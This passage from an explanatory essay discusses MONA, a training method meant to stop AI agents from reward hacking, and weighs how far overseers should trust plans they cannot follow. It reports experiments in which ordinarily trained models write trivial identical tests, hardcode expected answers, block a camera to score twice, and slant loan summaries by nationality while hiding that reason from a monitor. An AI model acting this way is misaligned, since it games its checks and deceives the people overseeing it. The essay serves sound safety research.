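But MONA only removes an incentive. An agent might still pursue an opaque strategy because of something it learned elsewhere in training, or happen upon one in which every step looks good.

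### Ten copies of one test

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests the program passed. This setup imitates future work that people can judge only with the system's help.

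With ordinary training, rewarding the model for passing its tests also reinforced writing easy ones. After about 500 rounds, when a problem asked for a program to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. All ten tests were correct, and its program passed them even though it returned any list unchanged.

The model trained with MONA had the same scoring rules, and its program sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the other model, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back.

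In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, discussed why his agent didn't write trivial tests too. Trivial tests are correct, so a scorer that judged only correctness would reward them just as well. Lindner thought the scorer probably favored broader tests slightly, though nobody had told it to. He and his colleagues hadn't tried a scorer without that preference. The protection therefore seems to have depended on a judge with some sense that ten identical tests are odd. An overseer in an unfamiliar field might lack even that basic sense of what looks wrong.

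MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a small penalty for long programs. They argue that such hacks are generally easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead in a single step.

### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

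Suppose the intended route takes five steps, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 12. The totals are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. A MONA agent compares only its possible next steps. The approval for each is what a well-behaved agent could still earn from the resulting position, which excludes any reward for a second box. A step along the intended route leaves four more, for an approval of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A step towards the camera might leave six, for an approval of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Both steps carry the same immediate penalty of 0.01, so the agent takes the intended route.

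*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the developers had released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent. Heath did not retrain these agents, so the figures confirm the developers' results but do not show that someone else would get the same results by training the agents again.

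The developers had calculated the approval from a program that already did the task properly, which a real overseer wouldn't have. When they added random errors to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did worse. It could recover by looking further ahead, and even with large errors there was some distance at which it did well without hacking.

Heath's new experiment replaced the calculated approval with a learnt one. One simple statistical model estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

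An agent that never moved would have the same perfect safety record, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath mostly ran each setting once. More training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back. So far, the experiment shows only that an agent that has learnt very little can easily avoid hacks.

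### What the overseer's judgement leaves out

*MONA* acknowledges that its method rules out incomprehensible plans that are very good as well as those that are harmful. It says AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because the move's foresight surprised people.

Filan thinks Move 37 is a poor example, since Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. A strong amateur would probably have scored it low, but a top professional might not have. Filan thinks some openings that Go programs discovered are better examples. Such an opening can look bad until a player has followed the line for about ten moves and found that the obvious replies don't work. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead might still approve it.

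Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This experiment would be very useful because it would measure how much skill is lost when an overseer rewards only what she can appreciate. Lindner expected such training to reach well beyond human level without finding every exceptional move, because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he could never have written. That is plausible for proposals, but a proposal comes with an argument he can read, and a learnt judgement may not.

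### Six ways to set the approval

How much skill gets through depends on how the overseer arrives at her approval. *MONA* lists six methods, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the approval is based on | Unexplained skill it admits | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Very little, since she must be able to use the result | Almost none, though one persuasive action can still fool her |
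| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Skill at finding and carrying out plans, if she can see why each step helps | A little, since she may misjudge what the agent will do next |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Whatever the predictor can foresee, even if she can't follow it | She has to trust the predictor, which may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
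| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses her score | Actions that help her for reasons nobody has noticed | The agent can learn to nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any strategy that works in the simulator | Nearly all, except against hacks that need something the simulator lacks |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything | All of it, because this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

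In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used predictions of how useful the agent's action would be, and they expect this to often be the right choice.

Under the strictest method, a grid operator would ask whether opening the Ridge line would help her if she ran the grid herself for the rest of the night. She would say no unless she already feared for the Coast line. If she assumed that the system would keep running the grid, she could give it credit for switching faster than she can, but she would still need to see why opening this line helps. She would start to approve the plan only if she relied on the storm forecaster or on results.

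One experiment tested what happens when approval depends on results. In an invented set of loan applications, a language model summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. The applicant's nationality, which the model was not supposed to use, always predicted the right decision. When approval for a summary depended on the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the model learnt to slant its summaries so that the copy made profitable decisions based on nationality, completing the hack without detecting it.

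Filan argues more generally that an overseer is in trouble if she can foresee a good-looking result but not how it comes about. She is safe if she doesn't foresee that a hack will produce such a result, or if she does but can tell that it is a hack. Lindner thought the dangerous case would be rare for a person who imagines the consequences step by step, but he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

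An operator might also approve the storm plan because the forecaster is usually right, expecting a good result without knowing how the plan would produce it. This might be reasonable for one plan, since a single decision doesn't change what the system learns. But if developers used thousands of such approvals as training rewards, they would restore much of the incentive that MONA removes.

### What happens to reasons when they earn approval

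An overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before she approves it. *MONA* allows this but warns that it can make single-step hacking more likely, presumably because the agent gains another way to make a bad action look good.

Kulveit worries about the same thing in people. In *Limits to Legibility*, he suggests that one process in the mind reaches conclusions and another produces justifications. If so, a demand for reasons pushes the second process to produce arguments for whatever the first has already concluded. The demand can also make the conclusions worse. Kulveit argues that a Go grandmaster who had to play the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player.

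He offers no measurements, but the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found in maths solutions is a cost of this kind.

The loan experiment shows what a rationalisation produced by training can look like. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the ordinarily trained model wrote in its summary that her debt was very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money she had left. Both summaries gave the same income and expenses, so an overseer who checked those figures would have found nothing wrong. Another model looked for any mention or hint of nationality and almost never flagged one.

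We can be fairly sure that nationality drove the decisions. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Someone who ignored nationality and went by income and expenses would be right 70 per cent of the time and average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinarily trained model did much better, and its score collapsed when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality and so *rewarded* the model for mentioning it, but the model still hid its real reason. The penalty, which Kulveit's argument suggests was the cause, therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. MONA stopped the reward for the final decision from reinforcing the summary, and the model then wrote neutral summaries and scored about 0.4.

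Developers can therefore reduce one kind of rationalisation by not rewarding an explanation for the success of the plan it accompanies. But they can't avoid rewarding the model for convincing the overseer, because her approval is the reward. Wen and colleagues' model became more persuasive but no better at its tasks, and Google DeepMind's later work with an AI judge had a similar result. MONA doesn't prevent this, because a model can persuade an overseer in a single step.

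Kulveit would rather hear about the experience behind a judgement and how often similar judgements have been right. In his example, someone who doubts that a productivity system would help a friend says she has met about a hundred similar people, and that hunches like this one have been right more than half the time.

Being right more than half the time is good enough for advice about productivity systems, but whether it is good enough for a power grid depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

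### How sure the operators would have to be

Suppose the operators could shift output between power stations, a plan they fully understand and value at 6. Opening the Ridge line is worth 10 if the unexplained part is sound and −20 if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is sound, the Ridge plan is better on average when

10 × *p* − 20 × (1 − *p*) > 6

This works out as *p* > 26/30, or about 87 per cent. In general,

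chance required = (value of explained plan + loss) / (gain + loss)

If a check during the storm lets the operators reverse the plan early enough to cap the loss at 5, the required chance falls to 11/15, or about 73 per cent. If the check itself lowers the payoff by 1 whatever happens, the gain is 9 and the loss 6, and the required chance rises to 80 per cent.

The operators could try to estimate this chance from the system's past plans. The last column of the table gives how many successes in a row would be good evidence that the system meets the requirement. A system that only just met it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

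| Situation | Chance required | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 87% | 21 |
| A free check caps the loss at 5 | 73% | 10 |
| The check costs 1 | 80% | 14 |
| No check, and the explained plan is worth 9 | 97% | 89 |
| No check, and a failure costs 200 | 98% | 156 |

An unexplained plan is much harder to justify when a good explained plan is available, because there is less to gain from taking the risk. It is also much harder to justify when the possible loss is severe. Overseers are most likely to insist on reasons for large, rare decisions, which have the shortest track records. For example, a region might not have 156 comparable storms in a century.

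### Where the number could come from without reasons

The forecaster may supply a probability itself. If it gives the Coast line a 90 per cent chance of failing, the operators can look up earlier forecasts where it gave the same probability and count how often the predicted failure happened. This track record is more useful than one of verdicts alone because it also tests the forecaster's confidence.

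A long record can mislead if it covers the wrong cases. Suppose engineers compare the forecaster with a simple rule they can read, using 1,000 past storms. The two agree on 900 storms and are right about 882 of those. They disagree on the other 100, and the forecaster is right about 70. The operators need the forecaster's unexplained judgement only when the two disagree, because otherwise they can act on the rule. Its 70 per cent accuracy in those cases is too low, even with a free check that caps the loss at 5. Its overall record of 952 out of 1,000, or about 95 per cent, looks easily good enough only because it includes the 900 storms on which the two agree.

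Relying on a track record also assumes that the next plan comes from the same process as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for a system that only forecasts, but much less so for one that searches through many plans to find one its overseer will approve, since it might behave well for years while the stakes are low. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition concern whether the expert could have learnt the task, so they help an overseer judge the forecaster, but not a system that can work out the right answer but has an incentive to give another.

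Partial reasons can improve the estimate even if the explanation remains incomplete. The operators might find that a second forecaster, trained on different storms, also picks the Coast line, or that the first changes its forecast sensibly when they change the wind speed. Either result would be a reason to raise *p* that they can check for themselves. Without such evidence, a figure like 87 per cent would only describe how the operators feel about the system.

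### What each response gives up

Refusing the Ridge plan secures the 6 points from shifting output between power stations. If the unexplained part had a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the Ridge plan would be worth 8.5 points on average, and operators would lose 2.5 by refusing it. At 80 per cent, it would be worth only 4, and they would gain 2 by refusing. Operators who can't tell these cases apart lose little by refusing, as long as they have a decent alternative. If their only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, the chance of soundness needed to justify the plan falls to 20/30, or about 67 per cent, and a rule of always refusing becomes harder to defend.

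The operators could also approve only the part of the plan they can check, which works surprisingly well here. They can't check that the Coast line will fail, but they can check and approve the instruction "If the Coast line trips, open the Ridge line." By the same approximate sums as before, the Valley line ends up carrying 552 megawatts whichever of the two lines goes out first. Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani's simulations also support switching after the first failure. Because the instruction applies only after the Coast line has failed, it needs no forecast, and it keeps the spare path available if some other line fails instead.

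The rearranged plan would leave less time to act. Between the two events, the Valley line would carry 700 megawatts, 100 more than its limit, and the operators would have to open the Ridge line before protective equipment disconnected the Valley line. They would probably need an automatic switch, which engineers would have to install and test before the storm. The approximate sums also leave out what happens in the first moments after a line trips, which now matters much more. Many plans can't be rearranged like this, because by the time anyone can confirm the unexplained part, it is too late to act on it.

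An overseer can shorten the steps, approving a little of the plan at a time and looking again before approving more. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up something people can't undo. In the grid experiment with the camera, agents could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes and therefore more moves. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many actions the shortest dangerous plan takes, so developers have to choose cautiously. Short steps also rule out plans that look bad until they are well under way, such as the Go openings that take ten moves to make sense. Some actions can't be split into smaller steps at all, such as opening or closing a power line.

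Limiting the damage lets the operators accept plans they understand less well, as the fall from 87 to 73 per cent shows. They might keep a crew at the substation, ready to reconnect the Ridge line, and agree beforehand which readings would require it. This costs money, and it fails if the system has left out a reason the line would be hard to reconnect. *MONA* also considers fixed limits on what an agent may do, for example when it manages the workload of a data centre. Such limits work when people know which actions are dangerous. They are much harder to write for an agent with general access to computers, because it usually has many ways to achieve the same thing.

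The last option is to train the overseer until she can judge the forecast herself. This gives up the least skill, because she learns to assess plans that once looked mysterious. But the training has to start long before the storm, and her own judgement may then be tacit too.

The training can also go wrong if it rewards only results. In the online discussion of *MONA*, a reader proposed letting a weaker, trusted model decide whether to follow a stronger model's advice, and training the weaker model as well. Another participant replied that a weaker model rewarded for solving the task would learn to accept the advice every time and would no longer restrain the stronger model. Similarly, if a grid company paid its operators for good outcomes and the system were right 95 per cent of the time, most of them would soon learn that the easiest way to do well was to approve everything.
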